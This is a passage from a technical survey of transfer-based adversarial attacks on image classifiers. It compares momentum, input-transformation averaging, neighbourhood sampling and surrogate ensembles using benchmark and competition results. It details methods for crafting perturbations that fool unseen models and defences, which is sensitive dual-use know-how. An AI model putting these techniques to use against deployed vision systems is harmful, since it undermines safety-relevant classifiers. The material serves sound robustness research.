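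That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive running totals share most of their terms. Even if all the gradients had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the totals after nine and ten steps would have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, found that gradients from successive steps, before accumulation, had a cosine similarity of nearly zero. Each gradient is then mostly noise, and summing them helps recover what they have in common. Suppose that any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.03 because they share a small component and are otherwise unrelated. A single gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the shared component, and the sum of ten has a cosine similarity of 0.49. On this reading, momentum is another average,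 taken over the points the attack passes through, and it requires no extra gradient computations. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the shared component will also fool other models, and the evidence for that comes from the transfer rates.

The second explanation is that steadier directions make the perturbation longer in the l-2 norm. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation has length 16 with I-FGSM and 22.6 with MI-FGSM. The effect could be large in real attacks, because the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps. If a pixel's update had a random sign at each step, its typical total displacement would be the budget divided by the square root of the number of steps. At a budget of 16, that is 11.3 for two steps and 3.6 for 20. Some of the fall from 37.1% to 15.5% may therefore come from perturbations that leave most of the budget unused.

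Momentum also makes the change more visible, as expected of a longer perturbation. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured visibility by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of altered and original images. The distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM at the same budget of 8/255.

Length cannot fully explain why momentum improves transfer. FGSM produces almost the longest perturbation the l-infinity ball allows, yet it transferred less well than MI-FGSM to every unseen network. Dong and colleagues found the same when they repeated their experiment with an l-2 limit equal to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16. The one-step attack used all of that length and fooled Inception-v4 41.0% of the time. The iterative attack reached 39.9% without momentum and 67.6%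 with it. No perturbation in that comparison can be longer than the one-step attack's, so the gain from 41.0% to 67.6% must come from the perturbation's direction.

### Looking ahead, and starting with momentum

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a variant called NI-FGSM, after a method that the mathematician Yurii Nesterov devised to speed up gradient descent. The running total already indicates roughly where the next step will go, so the attacker computes the gradient at a point further along that path:

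$$v_{k+1} = \mu\,v_k + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_k + \alpha\mu v_k)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x_k + \alpha\mu v_k)\|_1}$$

NI-FGSM still takes its step from x_k. In the two-pixel example, the first step changes the pixels by (4, 4) and leaves a running total of (0.4, 0.6). NI-FGSM would compute the second gradient at a change of (5.6, 6.4), then take its step from (4, 4). Computing the gradient further along the path lets it detect an overshoot one step sooner.

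On a photograph of 150,528 values, dividing the gradient by its l-1 norm leaves entries that average less than a hundred-thousandth in magnitude. Even at the tenth step, the look-ahead would shift a typical pixel by only about a ten-thousandth of a grey level, making NI-FGSM almost identical to MI-FGSM. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead fixes this. It multiplies the running total by 150,528, which doesn't change the signs in MI-FGSM but makes NI-FGSM's look-ahead comparable to an ordinary step.

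Momentum helps little in the early steps of an attack, because the running total contains only one gradient at the first step. Wang, Chen and colleagues addressed this with global momentum initialisation, which begins with five trial steps, each ten times the normal size. The attacker then returns to the original photograph, keeping the running total, and takes the usual ten steps. With a normal step of 1.6, each trial step is as long as the whole budget, so the trial gradients come from widely separated points of the ball. With a decay of 1.0, these gradients keep their full weight and make up five of the six in the running total at the first real step.

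With the initialisation, MI-FGSM's success rate in transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 44.4% to 54.1%, and NI-FGSM's rose from 52.1% to 58.7%. The initialisation increases the number of gradient computations from ten to 15, but extra steps alone would probably not have helped, because MI-FGSM gained little from them in 2017. Large steps were useful only in the trial run. When Wang, Chen and colleagues enlarged the steps of the attack itself, it overfitted, which is further evidence that pushing more pixels to the limit does not by itself produce transfer. The initialisation hardly changed the success rates against three adversarially trained networks, which went from 14.5%, 12.4% and 6.0% to 14.3%, 13.4% and 6.6%.

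### The same attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Papers on new attacks choose their own surrogates and baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs every attack under one set of conditions. The surrogate is a ResNet-50, and the data are 1,000 photographs compatible with ImageNet. The budget is 16/255, and untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255. Thirteen models then classify the results:

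- four convolutional networks: ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3
- four vision transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin
- five defences: an adversarially trained model, a denoiser, randomised smoothing (which adds noise to the input and takes a vote) and two methods that try to clean the image before classification

The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, where nearly every iterative attack succeeds. The last column below excludes the surrogate.

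| Attack | On ResNet-50 | Average of all 13 | Average of the 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM (Nesterov) | 100.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| MI-FGSM with global initialisation | 100.0% | 44.7% | 40.1% |

The ranking from 2017 still holds on newer models, but momentum's lead over FGSM has shrunk. On the 12 unseen models, momentum beats FGSM by 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 20 from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 in the original experiments. On VGG-16 the lead is only 3.3 points. In this benchmark, momentum mostly restores the transferability that I-FGSM loses by taking extra steps.

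Some of the narrowing occurs because the benchmark counts photographs that a model misclassified before the attack. The adversarially trained model misclassifies 39.7% of I-FGSM's images and 40.6% of MI-FGSM's. Most of those errors probably have nothing to do with either attack, so including them brings the attacks' averages closer together.

Nesterov's look-ahead adds 8.6 points on VGG-16 but less than one on ViT, so it helps most on networks that resemble the surrogate. The 2019 paper that introduced it suggested that the Adam optimiser might make the attack stronger still, but AI-FGTM, a later attack built on Adam, reaches 31.0% on the unseen models, slightly below plain MI-FGSM. Averaging gradients over several points near the image at every step, as variance tuning does, gives larger gains.

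### Replacing the sign step

Taking the sign moves every pixel by the same amount, however weak or uncertain its gradient. Two overlapping research groups have recently attributed the instability of MI-FGSM to this. They argue that since sign(v) = v/|v|, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step with a step size of α/|v| for each pixel, which grows as the gradient shrinks. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink as the search settles.

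In December 2025, Tao, Long and colleagues proposed AdaMI, which divides each pixel's running total by its own recent typical size:

$$s_{k+1} = \beta s_k + (1-\beta)\,v_{k+1}^2, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_k + \alpha_k\,\frac{v_{k+1}}{\sqrt{s_{k+1}+\delta}}\right)$$

All operations apply pixel by pixel, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The values of s for all pixels form the "adaptive matrix" of the title. With β = 0, the fraction equals the sign and the attack reduces to MI-FGSM. In the two-pixel example, with β = 0.5 and α held at 4, the second pixel would move by 5.7, 2.4, 5.1 and 2.7. It moves least at the two steps where the latest gradient and the total have opposite signs. The step size α also declines with the square root of the step number, so the attacker doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

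AdaMI's gains are small. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, it raised the attack success rate from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception-v3 and from 45.8% to 49.2% on MobileNet-v2. The perturbations also became more visible, with the Fréchet distance rising from 30.3 to 34.6. Tao, Long and colleagues chose β by a search that took transfer into account.

The method of Tao, Dai and colleagues, published two months later, lets each pixel's step size stay the same or shrink, but never grow. It raised the success rate of MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on a ViT. It also starts from a step size two to four times the usual one, again chosen by search, so the shrinking steps may not account for all of the improvement.

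Both papers prove that their attacks converge to the maximum of the surrogate's loss if that loss is concave, which would give it a single peak within the ball. This is a strong assumption, since Mądry and co-authors found many separate peaks in their clustering experiments. We can also infer little about other models from a proof about the surrogate. In tests by Tao, Dai and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 99.5% of the time but Inception-v3 only 13.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% for I-FGSM. This clearly shows that an excellent white-box attack can transfer badly, but it is not a pure test of how high an attack can push the loss, because AutoAttack only has to get each photograph across the surrogate's boundary.

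### Targeted attacks, where more steps help

Targeted attacks need more than a few steps to transfer best, so extra steps don't always cause overfitting. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they habitually stopped their attacks too early. The leading methods at the time trained additional models for each target class, but simple attacks that needed no extra training or data transferred surprisingly well when run to convergence.

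The loss function also affected transfer. The usual targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen class, so its gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident of that class. Zhao and colleagues instead raised the chosen class's logit directly. A logit has no upper limit and its derivative with respect to itself is always 1, so a long run keeps making progress after cross-entropy has stalled.

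Later work adopted both changes. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports attacks with the logit loss and 300 steps. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also gives targeted attacks 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted ones. Its logit attack produces the chosen label 22.8% of the time on VGG-16, 19.4% on Inception-v3 and 2.4% on ViT. In 2017 Dong and colleagues considered targeted transfer from a single ImageNet model impossible and tested targeted attacks only with several surrogates at once, using three times the usual budget.

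The difference between the two kinds of attack is plausible. An untargeted attack may succeed within a few steps, after which further steps mostly adapt the photograph to the surrogate. A targeted attack has further to go and may have made little progress after ten steps. The step sizes also differ. In the experiments where I-FGSM deteriorated, runs with more steps used smaller ones, whereas the benchmark's targeted attacks keep a step of 1.6/255 throughout, so a pixel can cross from one limit to the other many times before it settles.

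Overfitting also occurs in targeted attacks, but the number of steps is a poor measure of it. The self-universality attack of 2022 optimises the whole image together with a random crop of it. In the benchmark, after 300 steps with cross-entropy loss, it produces the chosen label every time on the ResNet-50 surrogate but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16. The logit attack, also run for 300 steps, succeeds 57.2% of the time on the same surrogate, but on VGG-16 it succeeds more than three times as often as the self-universality attack.

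## Averaging gradients over copies of one image

If the attacker resizes the photograph of the anemone fish, shifts it or adds a little noise, a single surrogate usually still recognises the fish, but its gradient changes. Averaging the gradients from such copies keeps what they have in common and cancels much of the rest. Momentum similarly combines gradients from the points an attack passes through. With altered copies, the attacker chooses the points, and each one usually requires an extra gradient computation.

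The general form of the idea is expectation over transformation. Researchers developed it for physical objects, which have to fool a classifier from many angles and in different light. The attacker picks a distribution of transformations τ, maximises the expected loss over it, and at each step estimates the gradient from m random draws:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell(f(\tau(x+\delta)),y)\big], \qquad g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f(\tau_j(x+\delta)),y)$$

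The gradient passes back through each transformation, so it always refers to the pixels of the original image.

A useful transformation leaves the image recognisable but changes the gradient. If a network gave the same output for every image and its transformed copy, the gradient through the copy would equal the ordinary gradient, and including it in the average would change nothing.

### Resizing, shifting and darkening

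The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size with a set probability, commonly 0.5, and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. It uses only one copy per step, so it computes no more gradients than MI-FGSM. Momentum adds together the gradients from differently sized versions of the fish across steps. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DIM raises MI-FGSM's average success rate from 38.3% to 49.6%.

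The translation-invariant method (TIM) is meant to average over shifted copies, but it computes only one gradient. Write S for a shift by (a, b) pixels and w for the weight of that shift. TIM assumes that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is about the same as at the original, which turns the weighted average into a blur:

$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, S_{-a,-b}\,\nabla\ell(S_{a,b}\,x) \;\approx\; W * \nabla \ell(x)$$

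Here W is the grid of weights and the star denotes convolution. A Gaussian kernel of 7 by 7 pixels replaces 49 shifts of up to three pixels each way. The assumption is a little odd, because in a network whose output was completely unaffected by shifts, the gradient would move with the picture, and moving it back would leave no blur.

TIM's benchmark average, 38.8%, is almost the same as MI-FGSM's, but the two methods do better against different models. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them, TIM succeeds 32.3% of the time and MI-FGSM 13.3%. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels change together, and a smooth perturbation probably survives cleaning better than a grainy one. Against the vision transformer Swin, TIM succeeds 19.0% of the time and MI-FGSM 28.1%.

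Averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image works much better than TIM's blur. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested an attack that uses views of the image from random angles, and one of their control runs used shifts alone. It averaged 20 gradients per step, on copies shifted by up to about 90 pixels in each direction. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled seven unseen models 69.9% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for TIM and 42.3% for MI-FGSM. The shifts were far larger than a blur can approximate, so the extra gradients may explain only part of the improvement.

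The scale-invariant method (SIM) darkens the image. It averages over five copies, with the pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

$$g = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(x/2^i),y\big)$$

SIM averages 47.9% in the benchmark, slightly less than DIM, although it computes five times as many gradients. The diversity ensemble method (DEM) resizes and pads the image, as DIM does, but uses several copies per step, each with its own resizing factor. It averages 68.1%, 18.5 points more than DIM.

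### Sampling the neighbourhood

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, added random noise instead of changing the picture's geometry. At each step their attack, VMI-FGSM, draws 20 neighbours of the current image. Each pixel value of a neighbour lies within 1.5ε of the current one, or 24 on the 0 to 255 scale at the usual budget. The neighbours may fall outside the budget, because only the final image has to respect it. From their gradients the attack computes a correction:

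$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla\ell(x_k+r_j) \;-\; \nabla\ell(x_k)$$

Wang and He call this the gradient variance, though it is really a difference between the neighbours' average gradient and the gradient at the image itself. The next step adds the correction before updating the running total:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla\ell(x_k)+c_{k-1}}{\|\nabla\ell(x_k)+c_{k-1}\|_1}$$

That makes 21 gradients per step and 210 over ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4 and from 13.1% to 32.8% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

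The formula adds the gradient at the current image and subtracts the one from the previous step, each at full size. The two would cancel if they were alike, but Wang, Chen and colleagues found that successive gradients in an attack are nearly at right angles, so much of their noise probably remains. A plain average over the neighbours avoids this problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plain average fooled eight unseen models 63.7% of the time, compared with 48.1% for VMI-FGSM. The plain average also sampled from a wider range, 2ε, which may explain part of the gap.

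### Broad peaks and narrow ones

The usual explanation for why the average gradient over a neighbourhood transfers better than the gradient at a point is that it leads to flat maxima. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks along some direction. One is 10 high and falls steadily to zero over one unit, and the other is 8 high and falls by only 1 per unit. If the target's loss has the same two peaks shifted by one unit, an image at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 0 on the target, and an image at the top of the broad one has a loss of 7. An attacker who maximises the loss at a single point picks the narrow peak, but one who maximises the average loss within one unit picks the broad peak, because its average around the top is 7.5 rather than 5.

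For small noise, drawn uniformly between −b and b for each pixel value, the preference is visible in a Taylor expansion:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+r)] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{b^2}{6}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The second derivatives sum to a negative number at a peak, and the sum is more negative for sharper peaks. The range of the noise therefore determines what the attack maximises, while the number of copies affects only how accurately the attack follows the gradient of that objective.

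*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds an explicit preference for flat maxima to the loss. Its attack, PGN (for penalising gradient norm), subtracts a multiple of the gradient's length from the loss, since gradients are small around a flat peak. Differentiating that penalty requires second derivatives, which PGN approximates with a second gradient. It samples a point x′ near the image, takes the gradient there, moves a short way downhill, takes another gradient and averages the two. Sampling 20 points within 3ε requires 40 gradients per step. In a test with I-FGSM, the approximation was much faster and nearly as effective. Exact second derivatives took 470 seconds for 1,000 images and fooled Inception-v4 39.2% of the time, while the two-gradient version took 96 seconds and reached 37.9%.

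PGN combines a penalty with an average, and the paper's ablations allow a rough separation of the two. These are success rates on Inception-v4 for perturbations made on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.8% |
| With the penalty, no sampling | 56.4% |
| With sampling, the penalty almost switched off | 85.3% |
| Full PGN | 91.6% |

For the third row, Ge and colleagues made the downhill move so short that the two gradients nearly coincided, which leaves a plain average of gradients over 20 neighbours. Its rate of 85.3% is far above MI-FGSM's, although they comment that the change turns PGN back into MI-FGSM. The plain average therefore provides most of PGN's gain. This is compatible with the flat-maximum account, because plain averaging already favours broad peaks.

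The benchmark's strongest neighbourhood method is MEF (maximin expected flatness). Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) described an early version in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. They maximise the average loss of the samples minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and they want the samples to include points where the loss is low. Searching for such points would normally take more gradients. They instead move each random sample by 0.15ε in a direction estimated from gradients computed in earlier steps, so 20 samples need only 20 gradients, half as many as PGN uses. The largest gain over PGN was in transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet-v2, where the success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.4%. Moving the samples by 0.2ε or more reduced transfer sharply.

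Niu and colleagues instead move each sample toward higher loss, along the sign of the previous sample's gradient, because they argue that seeking flatness alone leaves the attack in a flat region where the loss is low. This raised success on the eight unseen models from 63.7% to 79.9%. Samples chosen for low loss and samples chosen for high loss both beat random ones, which is difficult to explain with the flat-maximum account. Perhaps both choices help mainly by making the samples more varied. Ge and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet connects flatness to transfer.

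### How many copies

Think of each copy's gradient as the direction that would work on other models plus an error peculiar to this surrogate and this copy. For a given pixel, let the error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of m copies contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m²:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

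With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.6σ² at five copies and 0.525σ² at 20. As more copies are added, it approaches 0.5σ², the variance that two copies with independent errors would give. This limit, ρσ², comes from the error that the surrogate makes on every copy of the fish. The attacker can lower it only by choosing copies whose errors are less alike or by adding other models.

Averaging can remove only the variance above the floor, and m copies remove a fraction 1 − 1/m of it, whatever ρ is. That is 80% at five copies, 92% at 12, 95% at 20 and 99.5% at 200. Success rates may not follow the variance exactly, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's summed gradient, but they will probably level off between ten and 20 copies.

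They mostly do. All four of these ablations used Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Method | Effect of more samples per step | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | Large gain up to 20, slow increase afterwards | 20 |
| PGN | Rapid gain up to 12, slight increase afterwards | 20 |
| SMI-FGRM | Rapid gain, with a peak at about 12 | 12 |
| Early version of MEF | Still rising at 20 | 20, to limit the cost |

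Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced SMI-FGRM in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* and found that six, eight or ten samples gave far better results than MI-FGSM. Each sample starts from the one before, so the twelfth is typically about three and a half times as far from the image as the first. In a separate test of the sampling alone, 12 chained samples beat 20 independent ones in nearly every comparison. For example, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 91.9% of the time with chained samples and 86.9% with independent ones, when both attacks also used resizing, shifting and scaling.

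Another result from Niu and colleagues fits the formula well. When they guided each sample by the sum of all previous gradients instead of the latest one, the later gradients became very similar to one another, and success on unseen models dropped to 58.8%, lower than with random sampling. However, gradients can also be similar because they share the direction that transfers, which is desirable, so their similarity is an imperfect guide to ρ.

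### What the gain costs

The next table lists each attack's benchmark average and the number of gradients it needs for one image over ten steps, at the settings its developers or later users report. It includes three attacks not yet described. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. L2T searches at each step for the best combination of transformations. OPS combines many transformations with random noise and treats the surrogate together with each combination as a neighbouring model.

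| Attack | Gradients per image | Average of all 13 models | Average of the 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| TIM | 10 | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| DIM | 10 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| SIM | 50 | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| DEM | 10 per resizing factor | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| BSR | 200 | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6% | 68.2% |
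| OPS | 2,000 | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| L2T | Up to 2,250 | 76.4% | 74.5% |

The number of gradients is a poor predictor of success. DIM comes within about three points of VMI-FGSM's success rate with a twentieth of the computation. BSR, MEF and VMI-FGSM take nearly the same computation, yet their success rates span 25 points. L2T can use eleven times as many gradients as MEF and still scores slightly lower. RAP, an older flatness attack, searches for the worst point near the image inside every step, which takes about 3,400 gradients per image at the settings Ge and colleagues used. In their tests it fooled Inception-v4 84.5% of the time, while PGN reached 90.6% with 400 gradients.

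A fair comparison would give every attack the same number of gradients, and the benchmark doesn't do this. MI-FGSM at least loses little by being run so cheaply, because extra steps don't improve its transfer. The best evidence at fixed cost comes from Liang and colleagues, who kept 20 copies per step and changed only their kind. The averages below are for eight models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate:

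| The 20 copies | Average success |
|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.6% |
| Random changes of perspective | 80.7% |
| A mixture of perspective changes and simpler ones, such as shifts | 82.9% |
| Half that mixture, half resizing with local image fusion | 85.5% |

The choice of transformation therefore makes a difference of about 12 points at the same number of gradients. Adding two block-shuffling methods to the last mixture gave 85.2%, so more variety is not always better. Very strong distortion also made the attack less successful, presumably because the network no longer classified the copies correctly.

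Niu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their guided sampling averaged 82.1% on nine models, including the surrogate. Applying DIM's resizing to the samples raised this to 90.1% without adding gradients. Adding SIM's scaled copies also gave 90.1%, although five copies of each of the 20 samples would take 100 gradients per step.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, OPS averaged 93.2% with 200 copies per step and took 6.3 seconds per image, while their best fixed combination averaged 87.9% with 20 copies. According to the variance formula, going from 20 to 200 copies of the same kind should help little, which suggests that OPS gains more from the variety of its copies than from their number. Running OPS with 20 copies would test this directly.

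## Combining several surrogate models in one step

Adding other surrogates can cancel some of the errors that one surrogate makes on every copy of a photograph. At each step, the attacker must then combine several sets of scores and gradients into a single change to the image.

Liu and colleagues, whose four-network perturbations were the first to carry many chosen labels over to an unseen network, averaged probabilities. With p_t for the probability that surrogate t gives to the chosen label, their targeted attack minimised

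$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x')\Big)$$

Combining networks also helped targeted attacks on Clarifai.com. The researchers themselves judged that 18% of the targeted images made on four networks received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Untargeted attacks also improved. Between 94% and 100% of the examples made on four networks fooled the fifth, even though the typical change per pixel value was about 17, compared with 23 for single-network attacks.

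Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each surrogate with the Adam optimiser and added the four updates, rather than simply following the gradient of this formula. Adam divides each pixel's gradient by its recent typical size, so a surrogate with small gradients moves the image about as far as one with large gradients. Their results are therefore good evidence for using several surrogates, but weaker evidence for averaging probabilities in particular.

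### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

In an untargeted attack, let p_t be the probability that surrogate t gives to the correct label, and ℓ_t = −log p_t its loss. Averaging the losses gives every surrogate's loss gradient the same weight, 1/T. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm changes the weights. Since ∇p_t = −p_t∇ℓ_t, the gradient becomes

$$-\nabla \log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) = \sum_t \frac{p_t}{\sum_s p_s}\,\nabla \ell_t$$

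The attack now weights each surrogate in proportion to the probability that surrogate assigns to the correct label, so it concentrates on the surrogates it has not yet fooled.

Averaging logits creates one fused classifier. Write z_{t,c} for surrogate t's logit for class c, and p̄ for the softmax of the averaged logits. The gradient of the fused loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_c \big(\bar p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla z_{t,c}$$

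With averaged losses, each surrogate would use its own probabilities instead of p̄. If one network is close to classifying the anemone fish as an orange and another as a coral reef, loss averaging pushes each towards its own wrong label, whereas logit averaging pushes both towards whichever wrong labels score highest in the fused classifier.

A case with two classes makes the weights easy to compare. Everything then depends on each surrogate's margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the other one. Suppose the first surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the second, already fooled, gives it 0.1. The attack lowers both margins, with these weights on their gradients:

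| What the attacker averages | Formula for the weight | Surrogate at 0.9 | Surrogate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | (1 − p_t)/T | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities | p_t(1 − p_t)/Σp_s | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Logits | (1 − p̄)/T | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the ratio within each row matters, because the sign step ignores the overall size of the gradient. With averaged losses, the surrogate that is already wrong has nine times the weight of the one that is still right, because cross-entropy is steepest where the classifier is most wrong.

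Probabilities and logits give the same ratio here, but not when a surrogate is more confident. If the first probability is 0.99 instead of 0.9, averaging losses gives the fooled surrogate 90 times the weight of the other, averaging probabilities gives it nine times the weight, and averaging logits keeps the weights equal. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because doubling all of a network's logits also doubles the length of its margin gradients. Averaging logits or probabilities also requires surrogates that share one list of labels, which averaging losses does not.

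Dong and colleagues compared the three on four ImageNet networks, attacking three at a time and holding out the fourth as the target. These are the held-out success rates for MI-FGSM with equal weights, ten steps and a budget of 16/255:

| Network held out | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
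| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The order matches the weights in the two-class example. Averaging logits also worked best with FGSM and I-FGSM. Averaging losses fooled even the attacked ensemble slightly less often (96.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for logits), as one would expect if surrogates that were already fooled got most of the weight. But the choice of what to average matters less than momentum. Averaging logits beat averaging losses by four to nine percentage points, while adding momentum to I-FGSM with averaged logits gained 16 to 26 points.

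Adversarially trained networks were harder to attack. Dong and colleagues held out one of three such networks at a time and attacked the other six networks together for 20 steps. The success rates on the held-out networks were 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The same year, Google Brain ran a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference that tested such attacks against defences the attackers had never seen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and the leading entries. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and gave an attack a point each time a defence failed on one of its images.

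Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, giving seven equal weight and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 a quarter of that weight. It scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for an FGSM baseline. Sangxia Huang's entry came second with 77.7%, despite averaging losses instead of logits. It was more consistent across defences, fooling even the most resistant one on 34.1% of images, compared with 13.6% for the winning entry.

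Huang's attack also averaged gradients over random perspective changes of the image, and it dropped undefended networks from later steps because Huang saw little benefit in attacking them once they were fooled. In Huang's own tests, it fooled two held-out robust versions of Inception-v3 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. Dong and colleagues reached 37.6% and 40.3% on the same two networks, using surrogates similar in number and kind but different photographs. Huang had checked only that a standard Inception-v3 classified the photographs correctly, so the robust versions may have misclassified some of them before the attack. Even so, the difference between the two sets of results is far larger than any gap between combining logits and combining losses in Dong and colleagues' table.

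The targeted track barely tested transfer. The winning team saw no transfer of target labels between models, so it attacked public networks in common use. For budgets of 8/255 and above, it weighted Inception-v3 and a robust Inception-ResNet-v2 at 4/11 each, and three other robust networks at 1/11 each. Its score of 40.2% probably came largely from defences built on those networks.

FatFingers, the third-place team in that track, found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities, the opposite of Dong and colleagues' result for untargeted attacks. The two methods weight the surrogates differently, which explains the reversal. At the start of a targeted attack, the chosen label might have a probability of 0.01 on one surrogate and 0.0001 on another. Averaging probabilities gives the first about 99 times the weight of the second, so the attack does little to raise the label's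 probability on the second. Averaging losses weights the two almost equally at the start, and later gives more weight to whichever surrogate still assigns the chosen label a low probability.

FatFingers justified its choice by Jensen's inequality, according to which the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average probability:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t -\log p_t$$

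The right-hand side is an upper bound on the left, so a targeted attack, which lowers the loss, can limit the left-hand side by lowering the right. The bound doesn't help an untargeted attack in the same way, because that attack raises the loss, and raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity it bounds.

### When one surrogate dominates

A surrogate can dominate the ensemble because of its weight, but also because its gradients are longer. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) call the latter gradient domination in *TREND*. They plotted the gradients of three ResNet-18 classifiers that received the same image at different colour precisions, and found that the sign of the average gradient was almost identical to the sign of one classifier's gradient.

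The attacker can instead rescale each gradient to the same length before averaging, or average only the signs. The choice can change the step completely. Take two pixels and three surrogates, A, B and C, with loss gradients of (3, 7), (−0.8, −0.2) and (−0.7, −0.3). A's gradient has an l-1 norm of 10 and the others have a norm of 1. The last three columns give the first-order change in each surrogate's loss when both pixels move by one unit:

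| What the attacker averages | Pixel moves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | Up, up | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradients divided by their l-1 norm | Down, up | +4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Signs | Down, down | −10 | +1 | +1 |

Averaging the raw gradients gives a step that follows A alone. Averaging their signs takes a majority vote at each pixel, so B and C override A even at the second pixel, where their gradients are small. Rescaling each gradient before averaging preserves the relative sizes of its entries, and in this case the resulting step raises all three losses.

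Ravikumar and colleagues compared averaging raw gradients with averaging their signs, and also tested a stricter method that changes a pixel only when all the signs agree. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, averaging signs raised the success rate by a factor of up to 1.56 over averaging raw gradients. This advantage mostly disappeared at a budget of 0.03. The stricter method became less effective with more surrogates because the signs agreed on fewer pixels. The study measured success against the same ensemble used to create the examples, with predictions decided by majority vote, so the results give no direct evidence about transfer.

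### Gradient conflict

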